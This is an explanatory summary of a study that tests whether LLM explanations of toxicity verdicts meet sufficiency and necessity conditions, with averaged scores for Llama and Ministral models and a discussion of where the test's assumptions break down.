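*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* applies necessity and sufficiency to the logic of an explanation and never alters the text being judged. Its two conditions depend on the verdict:

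- If the verdict is "toxic", each reason should be sufficient, because one violation is enough to make a text toxic.
- If the verdict is "not toxic", each reason should be necessary, because the text is safe only if every possible violation is absent.

To test the first condition, the researchers show the model the text with just one of its own reasons and ask whether that reason is enough. To test the second, they leave out one reason and ask whether the remaining ones need an addition. The scores combine the model's answer, its confidence and the content of any new reasons, and higher is better. These are averages over five datasets, calculated from the published results:

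| Model | Sufficiency of single reasons | Necessity of single reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 70B | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Even the best scores are low, and neither is a clear success. Llama 8B often rated one reason as enough but then generated more. Ministral 8B scored well on necessity because it nearly always rated the remaining reasons inadequate, whatever the verdict.

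A model could meet both conditions perfectly with reasons that had no influence on its verdict. If a comment contains both a slur and a threat, the slur may have a necessity score of 0, like either insult in "You idiot, you moron". The slur is still a good reason under the argument test, because it would justify the verdict by itself.

Under these conditions, any one violation is enough to make a text toxic. The conditions would not fit the usual definition of hate speech, which requires both hostility and a protected target. A model that called either reason for "I hate women" insufficient by itself would be applying that definition correctly, but it would score lower on this test.
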